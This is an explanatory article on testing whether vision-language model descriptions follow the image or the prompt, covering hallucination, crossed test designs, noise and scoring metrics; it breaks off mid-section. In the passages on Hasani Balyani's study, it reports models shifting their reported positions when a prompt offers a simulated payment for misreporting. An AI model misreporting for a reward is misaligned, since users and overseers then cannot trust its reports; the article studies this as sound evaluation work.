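# Testing whether image descriptions by vision-language models follow the image or the prompt

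## How a vision-language model produces an image description

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and documents, and operate software from screenshots. When a VLM describes a picture, the description depends on the picture, the prompt (all the text that comes with the picture, including instructions, questions and background) and what the model learned in training. Readers can't tell from a description's fluency which of these it came from.

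*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that blind users have no independent way to confirm an AI description. In a diary study with blind and low-vision people, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), 34.6% of the follow-up answers about text and graphics contained at least one hallucination, a statement the picture does not support. Some hallucinations were wrong medication doses. Participants trusted the answers highly. The study discusses models like GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Clinicians have the same worry about scans, and the operator of a software agent needs to know whether the agent reported a confirmation message because the screenshot showed one or because its instructions implied there would be one.

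### From pixels to image tokens

A typical VLM uses a vision encoder, a connector and a language model to process a request such as a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel photograph of a table with two cups, sent with the prompt "Describe this image."

The encoder processes only the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes a common design in which the encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches, for example 16 by 16 pixels, and turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a transformer, a neural network whose layers let each vector take in information from the others. By the end, the vector for a patch on the rim of a cup also contains some information about the saucer and the table around it. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) points out a consequence for tests that delete parts of the model's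 input, which is that removing a vector after this stage may not fully remove what its patch showed.

The connector converts the encoder's output into image tokens, which are vectors of the size the language model uses. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, the connector is a small two-layer network that merges each 2-by-2 block of encoder vectors into one token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model.

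Companies publish less about how commercial models work internally, but their documentation explains how to count image tokens. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, counts one token for each 28-by-28-pixel patch, so the photograph of the cups becomes 36 rows of 36 tokens, or 1,296 in total. OpenAI's *Images and vision* describes 32-by-32-pixel patches for many of the company's models, which gives 1,024 tokens for the same photograph before any model-specific multiplier.

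Resizing can remove detail from an image before it reaches the encoder. Anthropic's older models shrink a photograph of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to 1,456 by 819. A cup 60 pixels wide in the original is then about 23 pixels wide, narrower than one patch. OpenAI's "low" detail setting gives the model a version of 512 by 512 pixels. If a description omits a small cup at the back of the table, the resizing may have removed detail that the model could not recover by attending more to the image.

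### Writing one token at a time

The language model also splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the Qwen2.5-VL models, the image vectors join the text vectors in the model's context, and the language model processes them like any other token vectors. Vo also describes designs that keep the image vectors outside the text sequence and let some layers of the language model access them.

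*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the image usually comes before the prompt, and that each position in the sequence can draw only on earlier positions. In a model of this kind, the prompt therefore cannot change how the model processes the image tokens, though it can change what later positions take from them.

The model then computes a next-token distribution, a probability for every possible next piece of text. It picks one piece, appends it to the sequence and repeats. If v stands for the image tokens, x for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the description, each step computes

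p(yₜ | v, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The model generates only text; the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes how training excludes image tokens from what the model has to predict. At the first step of the example, the sequence holds 1,296 image tokens and perhaps half a dozen prompt tokens. These counts don't measure influence. A few words of prompt can affect the description more than a thousand image tokens, because each token's effect depends on the learned weights.

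The last part of the formula is the text already written. Once the model has written "three cups", those words are input for everything after them, and "one of them behind the teapot" becomes a likely continuation whatever is behind the teapot. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) examined this by cutting off direct access to the image partway through, while keeping whatever the model had already computed. On synthetic tasks, cutting access before the model had stated the attribute it needed lowered accuracy. Supplying the attribute as text made direct access matter less. Even with the same answer so far, the model's dependence on the image varied with whether it had access to the image while processing the question. So the model copies some visual information into the prompt's vectors before it starts writing, and a test that blocks the image only during writing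 will miss that information.

The model's expectations come from its training. Qwen3-VL starts from a language model already trained on text. Its developers first trained the connector alone, on about 67 billion tokens of captions and similar data, and then the whole model on roughly two trillion tokens of mixed text and image data. Throughout this kind of pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token. The image helps with this when the text alone leaves the next word open, so *Logit Lens Supervision* goes a little too far in arguing that the objective contains no incentive to preserve image content. But when the text already settles the word, using the image doesn't improve the prediction. The captions can add to the problem. For Qwen3-VL, an earlier model rewrote web captions using the text that originally accompanied each image, so some details may come from the web page and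 not from the picture.

### Three ways to get "three"

Suppose the description of the two cups begins "Three cups stand on a table." The error could be a misperception, since a sugar bowl sits near the cups and, at the resolution available, its image tokens are similar to a cup's. It could also come from a prior, which is how likely training has made a claim before the model uses the image. Cups come in sets, usually of more than two, so "three" may be the more usual word. Or the model could have copied the number from a prompt such as "describe the three cups". A claim is prior-driven if the model makes it because it is usual, whatever the image shows, and prompt-driven if the model makes it because the prompt states, implies or suggests it.

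Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope to tell these causes apart, using objects instead of numbers. For a photograph of a baseball game, they tested perception by asking whether the image contains a bat (present) and whether it contains a statue (absent and out of place). They tested the prior by asking whether it contains a baseball cap (absent but plausible). Then they added a false presupposition by asking what logo appears on the batter's cap. The table gives the percentage of correct responses; for the last question, a correct response rejects the presupposition.

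| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Plausible absent object, presupposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (2024) | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

These models are small, older and open-weight, and they gave yes-or-no or short answers rather than descriptions. A similarly sized Qwen3-VL model from late 2025 rejected the presupposition 81.6% of the time, so the weakness is now much smaller but still present.

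Khayatan and colleagues conclude that the text of the instruction can contribute more to hallucination than the prior does. The large drop in the last column supports this conclusion, but the benchmark's questions only presuppose plausible objects, not ones like the logo on the statue. The prior and the prompt therefore favor the same answer. A low score may also partly reflect a habit of answering questions as posed, since the model has to correct the question without being asked to.

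### Accuracy, sensitivity and grounding

A model can produce a correct description without using the image. If the prompt mentions "the two cups", the model can write "two" without using any image tokens. It can also do so if its prior happens to favor two. Some benchmark questions can also be answered correctly without the image. *MMGist* (2026) found 66.7% accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, when the diagrams were left out. On the questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), however, the accuracy of open-weight models fell to between 1% and 9% without the image.

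A wrong description may also depend on the image. If the sugar bowl caused the "three", taking the bowl off the table would change the answer to "two". Lan and colleagues replaced an object in a photograph with an unrelated one and asked models whether the original object was there. The models still answered "yes" between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B, 2025) and 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of the time. Lan and colleagues also measured log p(yes) − log p(no), the model's preference for "yes" at the first word of the answer. Even after the replacement, this preference was well above its level with no image, which means that the rest of the scene was supporting the wrong answer.

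Four properties need separate names. Accuracy is whether the description is true of the image, and judging it takes only one run and a known correct answer. Image sensitivity is how much the output changes when only the image changes, and prompt sensitivity is how much it changes when only the prompt changes. Measuring either sensitivity takes at least two runs but no known correct answer. A claim is grounded when it is true of the image and the model makes it because of the image.

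Two models can be equally accurate but differ in sensitivity, meaning how often their answers change when the image changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) gave medical questions to variants of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, once with the right image and once with a random image from the same benchmark. On 100 radiology questions, a variant with extra training on text alone and a variant with extra training on images and text both scored 63% with the right images. With random images, the text-only variant changed 42% of its answers and the image-and-text variant changed 29%. A question such as "Is the liver normal?" can have the same correct answer for two different scans, so Zafar and colleagues go too far in treating every unchanged answer as one that ignores the image. The image-and-text variant also lost more accuracy with the random images, 17 percentage points against 14, so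 its changes reduced its accuracy more on average. All these differences are uncertain with only 100 questions, but they show why judging grounding from sensitivity requires a known correct answer for each image.

*Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA* (2023) counts an answer as well grounded only if it stays the same when the model receives just the relevant objects in the picture and changes when the model receives just the irrelevant ones. In *Grounding on Request*, Dassen, Martin and colleagues (2026) edit the content instead. Their example is a picture of a purple frog with a caption that calls it green. A model told to follow the image correctly answers "purple", but when the frog in the picture is changed to orange and the caption is kept, the model answers "green". The correct first answer therefore didn't show that the model would follow the picture.

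They call a result FLIP when the model answers correctly before the edit and again after it. They tested Gemma-3-4B (2025) and two small Qwen3.5 models (2026) on four benchmarks, where the models chose from fixed candidate answers. In all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, at least a tenth of the initially correct answers failed to follow the edited image, and in nine of them at least a quarter did.

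### What a prompt may change

High prompt sensitivity is not a fault in itself. A prompt can set a description's language, length, tone and focus, so someone who asks for one sentence in French about the tablecloth should get that. The right description can also depend on where the image appears. W3C's *alt techniques*, a draft guide from the web's standards body to writing text alternatives for images, gives the example of a company logo that needs different text when it is part of the branding on a home page than when it is a navigation icon elsewhere. But the prompt should not change what the description says is in the picture. If the picture shows two cups, the description should not say there are three because the prompt does.

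Dassen and colleagues also test this side with STAY, which requires an answer to be correct and to remain correct when only the competing text changes. Under instructions to follow the image, 11 of their 12 combinations lost at least a tenth of the initially correct answers. This requirement assumes that the user wants the image described. If the user asks the model to go by the caption instead, the model should follow the caption.

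The line is harder to draw for free-form descriptions, because they can differ without contradicting each other. If the prompt is about the tablecloth, the description can leave out the cups. But if the prompt is about "the cup on the table" and the description mentions "the cup" when the picture shows several, it falsely implies that there is only one. A prompt can also include information that the picture cannot show, such as that the kitchen belongs to a grandmother. The description may repeat this, as long as it does not present the grandmother as visible.

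An image may not show clearly how many objects are present. For example, it might show two cups and half of a dark shape behind a teapot, while the prompt mentions that somebody put out three cups. The prompt can reasonably make a third cup more likely. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that suppressing a model's expectations can remove a useful inference when the image is ambiguous, and it distinguishes absent objects from those that are merely not visible. A good description would report two cups and a shape that may be a third, but a scoring scheme that accepts only "two" or "three" would mark it wrong.

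## Designing a test that varies the image and the prompt

A crossed design measures image sensitivity and prompt sensitivity in a single test. The tester combines every image with every prompt and runs each combination (a cell) many times. Comparing two cells that differ only in the image gives an image effect, and comparing two that differ only in the prompt gives a prompt effect. The differences between repeated runs of the same cell give the noise floor.

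### A worked example with cups

In this hypothetical example, image A shows two cups on a table, and image B shows the same table with three. The neutral prompt is "Describe this image", and the leading prompt is "Describe the three cups in this image", which gives the correct count only for image B. The tester runs each of the four image-prompt combinations 50 times, using a new conversation each time, and counts the descriptions that mention three cups.

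| | Neutral prompt | Leading prompt | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A (two cups) | 4% | 60% | 56 points |
| Image B (three cups) | 92% | 98% | 6 points |
| Image effect | 88 points | 38 points | |

If p(i, x) is the share of descriptions of image i under prompt x that contain the claim, then

image effect under prompt x = p(B, x) − p(A, x)

prompt effect on image i = p(i, leading) − p(i, neutral)

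interaction = [p(B, leading) − p(A, leading)] − [p(B, neutral) − p(A, neutral)].

The interaction is how much the image effect changes when the prompt changes. Here it is 38 − 88 = −50 points. Subtracting the prompt effects gives the same number, 6 − 56 = −50.

Under the neutral prompt, the model nearly always follows the image. Under the leading prompt, most descriptions of image A are wrong. The image still has an effect, since "three" is 38 points more common for image B, where it is true, than for image A. A tester who tried only image B with the leading prompt would have seen 98% correct descriptions and missed the problem.

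With n runs per cell, the standard error of the difference between two shares p₁ and p₂ is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]. For the prompt effect on A, this is about 7.5 points, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of about 41 to 71 points. The interval for B is about −2 to 14 points, so 50 runs per cell don't establish that the leading prompt has any effect on B.

The interaction needs careful interpretation because "three" already appears in 92% of the neutral descriptions of B, so the leading prompt can add at most 8 points. One check is to repeat the calculation with log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. The interaction is still negative on that scale, at about −2.1, but its rough 95% interval runs from −4.8 to 0.6, which includes zero. The percentages are therefore evidence that the picture makes less difference to the output under the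 leading prompt, but not that the model itself weighs the picture differently.

The figures 88 and 56 also don't show that the model relies more on pictures than on prompts, because a third cup in plain view is a large change to the picture. A smaller cup or a more insistent prompt could reverse the order. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of 11 kinds of image and prompt change on 22 older VLMs, using multiple-choice questions. It rescaled each above-chance score s to (s − r)/(1 − r), where r is the score from guessing, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect. The models were sensitive to changes in both inputs, especially those that changed the right answer, such as adding "not" to the question. The rescaling corrects for some questions being easier to guess, but not for differences in the size of the changes, such as between blurring a photograph and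 rewording a question.

### Measuring the noise floor

On image A with the leading prompt, 60% of the descriptions mention three cups, so two runs with that image and prompt will differ on this about 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A tester who ran each prompt only once on image A would get "three" only from the leading prompt 58% of the time, the same result from both prompts 41% of the time, and "three" only from the neutral prompt about 2% of the time.

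The noise floor can be subtracted from the difference between two cells:

excess difference = d(between cells) − ½[d(within cell 1) + d(within cell 2)],

where d is the average difference between two outputs. On image A, a neutral and a leading description disagree about "three" 59% of the time, and the average disagreement within the two cells is 28%, which leaves 31%. For a yes-or-no feature this excess is always the square of the effect, here 0.56². The same subtraction works if d is a distance between whole descriptions.

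Variation between runs can be much larger than the effect being measured. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, ran Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (2025) 64 times on each image and measured the length of its reasoning. Going from one distracting object to four shortened the reasoning by about 37 tokens on average, but the standard deviation between runs on the same image was 122 tokens. They had to average over 4,050 images per condition to estimate the effect well, at 36 tokens give or take 10.

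Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell what caused an answer to change. In *It's Not What the Image Shows*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) gave 13 VLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 200 sentences with phrases such as "kicked the bucket". The models chose one of four labels for how literal the phrase was, with instructions to ignore any picture. Attaching a picture that matched the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and a misleading picture changed 19.4%. Deleting the instruction to ignore the picture changed 11.6%. Omar and colleagues conclude that the presence of a picture matters and its content doesn't. But the two pictures led to different labels in 17.1% of cases. Since they ran each test case only once, that figure could reflect the content of the pictures, ordinary variation between runs, or both.

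Measuring random variation between runs requires repeating the same prompt, because rewording it adds the effect of the wording. *MYOPIA* (2026) warns that a field for repeated measurements in its released data actually indexes ten different wordings, so it measures sensitivity to wording. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), a study of text-only models, computes one standard deviation over ten random seeds with a fixed prompt and another over 30 wordings. A simple check is to split the 50 neutral runs on image A into two halves and compute a "prompt effect" between them. Any effect well above zero would point to a fault in the test, such as a model update partway through. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test of this kind, comparing two samples from the same model.

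### Temperature

Temperature controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. At 0 it always picks the most likely one, but some noise remains in practice. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. *GYROval* (2026) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight language model at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs. In *A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) repeated the same yes-or-no judgments five times, and its accuracy differed by up to 7 points between rounds.

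Temperature 0 also changes what the test measures. Suppose the count in the cup example depends on a single token, and the table's percentages are the model's probabilities for "three". At temperature 0 the model would write "three" in every cell except A with the neutral prompt. The prompt effect on A would rise from 56 points to 100, and the image effect under the leading prompt would fall from 38 points to zero. For this reason, Miller (2024) advises in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. It is better to repeat the runs at the temperature users will have.

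For one-word answers, Miller recommends using the answer's next-token probability where available, which removes the sampling noise. Free-form descriptions still need repeated runs. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) first generated image descriptions by always taking the most likely token, then repeated the experiments at temperature 1.0 with three random seeds and found the same trends.

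### Why 50 runs on one image are not enough

The interval of 41 to 71 points applies only to image A. More runs on that image would narrow the interval but would not show the prompt's effect on a photograph of four cups or of a crowded shelf. In the example, the same change of prompt has an effect of 56 points on one image and 6 on the other.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from repeated answers to one question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the prediction noise. For a prompt effect averaged over n images with K runs per cell, the variance is roughly

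(τ² + σ²/K) / n,

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effect from image to image and σ² is the variance of the difference between single runs. Increasing K reduces only the second term, while increasing n reduces both.

Suppose τ is 30 points and σ is 53 points, the value for image A. With 100 runs, a tester could run one image 50 times with each prompt, and the standard error for images in general would be about 31 points. If the tester instead ran 50 images once with each prompt, it would be about 9 points. Some repetition is still worthwhile. In one of Miller's examples, where questions vary evenly in difficulty, asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking it four times cuts the variance by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

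Even a test with 20 images can give a misleading result. *Read, Then Shade?* (Hasani Balyani, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) by showing it a red circle above a numbered axis and asking for the circle's position as a single number. Some prompts offered a simulated payment for a report three units to one side of the true position. In the first 20 scenes, the offer shifted reports by 1.0 unit less (95% interval 0.3 to 1.8) when the model had to read the position from a picture than when the prompt stated it in words. Over all 100 scenes, the difference fell to 0.3 units and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

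To get an interval that covers other images, the tester can resample the images with a paired bootstrap:

1. Treat images A and B as one unit, along with all their prompts and runs.
2. From a test with, say, 100 such units, draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
3. Recompute the average image effect, prompt effect and interaction.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

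Keeping each unit whole accounts for the similarity between runs on the same picture. Treating 10,000 runs on 100 pictures as 10,000 independent observations makes the interval too narrow. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error. Keeping units whole also keeps the cells paired, which removes noise they share. If the objects in a picture are hard to count under both prompts, that difficulty largely cancels in the difference between them. In Wang's example, which compares two language models on 164 programming problems, scores must differ by 11 points to be statistically significant without pairing. With pairing and averaging over repeated answers, 2 to 4 points are enough.

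The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of images. With a single pair, every draw returns the same pair, so the interval has zero width. Even with more pairs, the interval applies only to images like those in the test. Prompts also need variety, because a single sentence about "the three cups" can't represent leading prompts in general.

### Other choices that alter the result

**Image size.** The two images in a pair should have the same pixel dimensions. Many VLMs divide an image into tiles or tokens according to its size, so a tiny crop can change the arrangement. In *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026) changed the height or width of images by one pixel and compared changes that switched the arrangement with changes that didn't. Across seven open-weight models giving short answers, including Qwen3-VL-32B (2025), the changes that switched it flipped answers between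 right and wrong 5.6 percentage points more often. In 59% of 300 errors caused by such a switch, the model could still read the answer when told exactly what to read, so these errors also depended on the prompt.

Schild and de Melo (2026), in *Can't Find Waldo*, added white margins to otherwise unchanged pictures. Margins that extended the image in one direction reduced accuracy by 5% to 18%, depending on the model. Lower resolution affects some models far more than others. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) fell to 8.7% when the images shrank to 64 by 64 pixels, while GPT-4.1 (2025) was almost unaffected.

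Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity of Generative VLMs to Semantically and Lexically Altered Prompts*, asked GPT-4o (2024) which of three captions failed to match a picture. On one set of captions, allowing the answer "none" lowered accuracy from 68% to 48%, even though one caption was always wrong. Results from multiple-choice questions may therefore not carry over to descriptions. The answer format should also stay the same when the prompt's wording changes. Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Vision Language Models through Multi-dimensional Experiments with Vision and Text Features*, found that more specific prompts helped Qwen2.5-VL models count the stars on altered flags. But the most specific prompt also asked for the coordinates of every star, so the gain may come from listing the stars rather than from the clearer wording.

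Reasoning before answering can change how a model uses the picture without changing its accuracy. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B (2025) counted objects in photographs no more accurately when it reasoned step by step. Blocking its access to the image tokens while it wrote reduced the accuracy of its step-by-step answers but not its direct ones. For Hasani Balyani's 3B model, the difference between pictures and text nearly disappeared when the model wrote down the circle's position before reporting it. A tester should also count unfinished answers separately. When Hasani Balyani tried Qwen3-VL-4B (2025), it reasoned despite a request not to, and 16 of 30 outputs were incomplete after 1,024 tokens.

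A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's message, and it counts as part of the prompt. An instruction there to be brief or to trust the user's information can change how much the image and the rest of the prompt affect the description. A test of how an app behaves should run through the app, since its system prompt may differ from the one in a direct connection to the model. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which asked VLMs to predict viewers' emotions, tested 13 variations of its prompt, including personas in the system prompt. It changed one component at a time, which makes it possible to tell which component caused a difference.

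A famous photograph may have appeared in the training data with its caption. A model that recognizes the photograph can recall the caption without reading the details, so swapping in another famous photograph will still produce a large image effect. Private photographs taken for the test avoid this problem. So do newly generated scenes like Hasani Balyani's, where the program that draws each scene also records the right answer. However, results on simple shapes against a plain background are weak evidence of how a model will describe a cluttered kitchen. Changing a detail of a familiar image is a harder test, because the model's prior then favors the old answer.

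### What an average can hide

Suppose the tester runs 100 pairs of cup pictures and finds an average image effect of 66 points under the neutral prompt. The effect could be close to 66 points on every pair, or it could be 88 points on 75 pairs and zero on the other 25, perhaps because the extra cup in those is small or partly hidden. The bootstrap interval around 66 doesn't distinguish these two cases, so the tester should plot the effect for each pair and report the share of pairs with no detectable effect.

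In Hasani Balyani's results, similar averages hid very different individual reports. Over the 100 scenes, the offer of payment shifted the reports by an average of 3.0 units when the prompt stated the position and 2.7 when the model had to read it from the picture. All 100 reports moved by exactly three units when the position was stated, but only 68 did when the model had to use the picture. Another 20 stayed at the true position, and the remaining 12 fell short, went the wrong way or overshot, some by enough to pull the average back up. In a second study with 120 new scenes, reports stayed at the true position in 18 of the 60 scenes where the payment favored a report to the left, and in 2 of the 60 where it favored the right.

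Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an overall score. In the study by Omar and colleagues, attaching a picture changed about a fifth of the labels, yet the models agreed with human annotators on 54.4% of labels without a picture, 53.7% with a matching one and 54.7% with a misleading one. Averaging over prompts carries the same risk, as *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) acknowledges about its five prompt variants.

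Finding a group of image pairs with no image effect takes more runs per image than estimating the average effect. If "three" appears about half the time, the standard error of the image effect for a single pair is about 32 percentage points with five runs per cell and 10 with 50. Some pairs will show no effect by chance, so the tester should rerun every pair that shows none and judge it by the new runs alone. To learn whether small or hidden cups cause the lack of effect, the tester needs new pictures with such cups.

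It also helps to read the descriptions. A pair has an image effect of zero if the model writes "three cups" for both pictures, which suggests that a prior or the prompt is overriding what they show. The effect is also zero if the model writes "some cups" for both, but in that case neither description is wrong.

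## Scoring free-form descriptions

The cup test checked only whether a description mentions three cups. A full description contains many claims, and changing the image or prompt can affect any of them. To measure these effects, the tester splits each description into single claims, checks each one against the image and compares the claims across conditions.

### A worked example

Suppose image A shows two white cups on a wooden table, beside a teapot with a tag that reads "MINT". The camera is too low to see into the cups. With the neutral prompt, the model writes: "Two white cups stand on a wooden table beside a teapot. A tag on the teapot reads MINT." With the leading prompt, it writes: "Three white cups stand on a wooden table beside a teapot. The cups are full."

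| Type | Claim | Neutral prompt | Leading prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | There are cups; there is a table; there is a teapot | Supported | Supported | None |
| Count | Number of cups | "Two": supported | "Three": contradicted | Changed |
| Attribute | The cups are white; the table is wooden | Supported | Supported | None |
| Attribute | The cups are full | Not mentioned | Undecidable | Appeared |
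| Relation | The cups are on the table; they are beside the teapot | Supported | Supported | None |
| Text | The tag reads "MINT" | Supported | Not mentioned | Vanished |

Each description makes nine claims. The picture supports all nine in the neutral description. In the leading description, it supports seven, contradicts one, and isn't enough to decide the other.

Comparing conditions still takes repeated runs, and each claim has its own image effect, prompt effect and noise floor. With dozens of claims, a few will differ between conditions by chance, so the tester should choose the important claims in advance or confirm any surprising differences with new runs.

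Claims in the same description also depend on each other, because the model builds on what it has already written. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) compared an early captioning model's usual captions with those it produced when blocked from naming absent objects. The words after the blocked one also differed 47.3% of the time. Ten false claims in one description may therefore come from one mistake, which is another reason to resample whole image pairs in the bootstrap.

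### Rules for splitting and labeling

*FaithScore* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this procedure, picks out the descriptive parts of an answer, extracts single facts from them and checks each fact against the image. A language model can extract the facts. *IntroConformal* (2026) includes a prompt for this that requires each claim to express one fact, make sense without the surrounding text and add nothing to the original. The prompt excludes evaluative remarks such as "a serene backdrop".

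It also removes hedges, so "there may be a third cup behind the teapot" becomes "there is a third cup behind the teapot". A careful description of a half-hidden shape would then count as an error. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) told annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts a hedge as an error only when the picture leaves no real doubt. In a test of prompts, it's best to keep the hedge as part of the claim, since a leading prompt might change "may be" to "is".

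The tester also needs a rule for claims that the picture can neither confirm nor refute. Mickus and colleagues count such factual claims as hallucinations, which would give the leading description two errors instead of one. If these claims have a separate label, readers can choose whether to count them as errors. Error types can also overlap. Annotators often disagreed with the expected label about whether a model had invented something or mischaracterized something present. A sugar bowl described as a third cup could be an invention, a mischaracterization or a miscount, so the tester should write down how to label such cases before labeling starts.

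*ClaimDiff-RL* offers a shortcut for comparing two conditions. A model lists the differences between two descriptions and checks each against the image, which may support one side, both or neither. In the example, only three points would need checking. But if both descriptions wrongly said "three cups", the method would miss the error because there would be no difference to list.

*ClaimDiff-RL* also shows why omissions should be recorded. When its developers trained a captioning model based on Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) to maximize one overall quality score, the model hallucinated less but left out more facts and wrote much shorter captions.

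### CHAIR, POPE and AMBER

Much of the published evidence uses three older instruments that check mainly objects. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in 2018, before VLMs of the current kind existed. It has two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = objects mentioned but absent from the image / all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions that mention an absent object / all captions.

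The method looks only for the 80 kinds of object labeled in MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A program turns plurals into singulars and uses a synonym list to map words to objects, such as "player" to "person". It counts an object as present if the object appears in the image labels or in captions people wrote for the photograph. On the standard test images, models of the time mentioned an absent object in 7.4% to 17.7% of their captions.

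Both descriptions in the example have a CHAIR score of 0%, even though one gives the wrong number of cups. The cups and table they mention are present, and "teapot" is not on the list. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* notes that CHAIR ignores counts and also produces some false alarms. For example, if a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy an afternoon, CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. Matching words without context is a particular problem with leading prompts, because CHAIR counts "dog" as a hallucination even when a model correctly writes "there is no dog."

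Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that CHAIR scores changed greatly between two similar instructions. When they asked for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the share of mPLUG-Owl (2023) captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. The captions were also nearly three times as long, which gave the model more chances for mistakes. Li and colleagues treat this as instability in the metric. But the share of mentioned objects that were absent also doubled, from 14.8% to 30.2%, so the wording affected how accurately the model described the pictures.

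They proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) as a more stable alternative. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half of them about absent objects. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common in the whole collection, or because they often appear with the objects in the picture. The scores include accuracy, F1 (which combines precision and recall for "yes" answers) and the share of "yes" answers. That share matters because a model can raise its F1 by answering "yes" to almost everything. On the random questions, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" 96% of the time and had an F1 of 68% but an accuracy of only 53%.

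POPE tests whether a model accepts an object that someone else names. A model might correctly say there is no dog when asked, yet add one to its own description, or the reverse. POPE's labels also had errors. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabeled its 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B (2024) fell from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. Many of the models already got more than 90% of both kinds of question right, so even the corrected test is poor at distinguishing good models. *H-POPE* (2024) adds finer-grained questions about attributes, and the HalluScope benchmark uses many more images and isn't limited to a fixed list of objects.

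Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, returned to free-form descriptions. Their annotators listed the visible objects in 1,004 images, including background objects such as floors, and the models responded to "Describe this image." If R is the set of objects in a description and A is the set of objects on the annotators' list, then

CHAIR = 1 − |R ∩ A| / |R|

coverage = |R ∩ A| / |A|.

The hallucination score is the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object. If the list for image A were cup, table, teapot, tag and wall, the neutral description would cover 80% of it and the leading one 60%. Both would have a hallucination score of zero.

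Coverage helps to interpret the other two scores. In GPT-4V's (2023) descriptions, 4.6% of the objects mentioned were absent from the image, compared with 5.5% in Qwen-VL's (2023). But 30.7% of GPT-4V's descriptions mentioned at least one absent object, compared with 23.6% of Qwen-VL's. GPT-4V also covered more of the listed objects, 67.1% compared with 49.4%, so it had more opportunities for error.

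*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that CHAIR figures from AMBER and from the original method are not interchangeable. AMBER averages per-image scores, while the original method pools object mentions across all images. If one description mentions two objects, one of which is absent from its image, and another mentions eight that are all present, AMBER's method gives 25% and pooling gives 10%.

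No single score has replaced these three. According to Vo, researchers usually report CHAIR and POPE alongside task-specific tests. Some now use a model to find errors that a fixed list misses. For example, *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (2025) uses GPT-4o (2024) to list the correct and hallucinated elements in a description and rate how severe each hallucination is.

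### Text-embedding distance

A quicker way to compare descriptions is to measure the distance between their embeddings. A text-embedding model turns a passage into a vector, and passages with similar meanings should have similar vectors. This method needs no claims, labels or judge.

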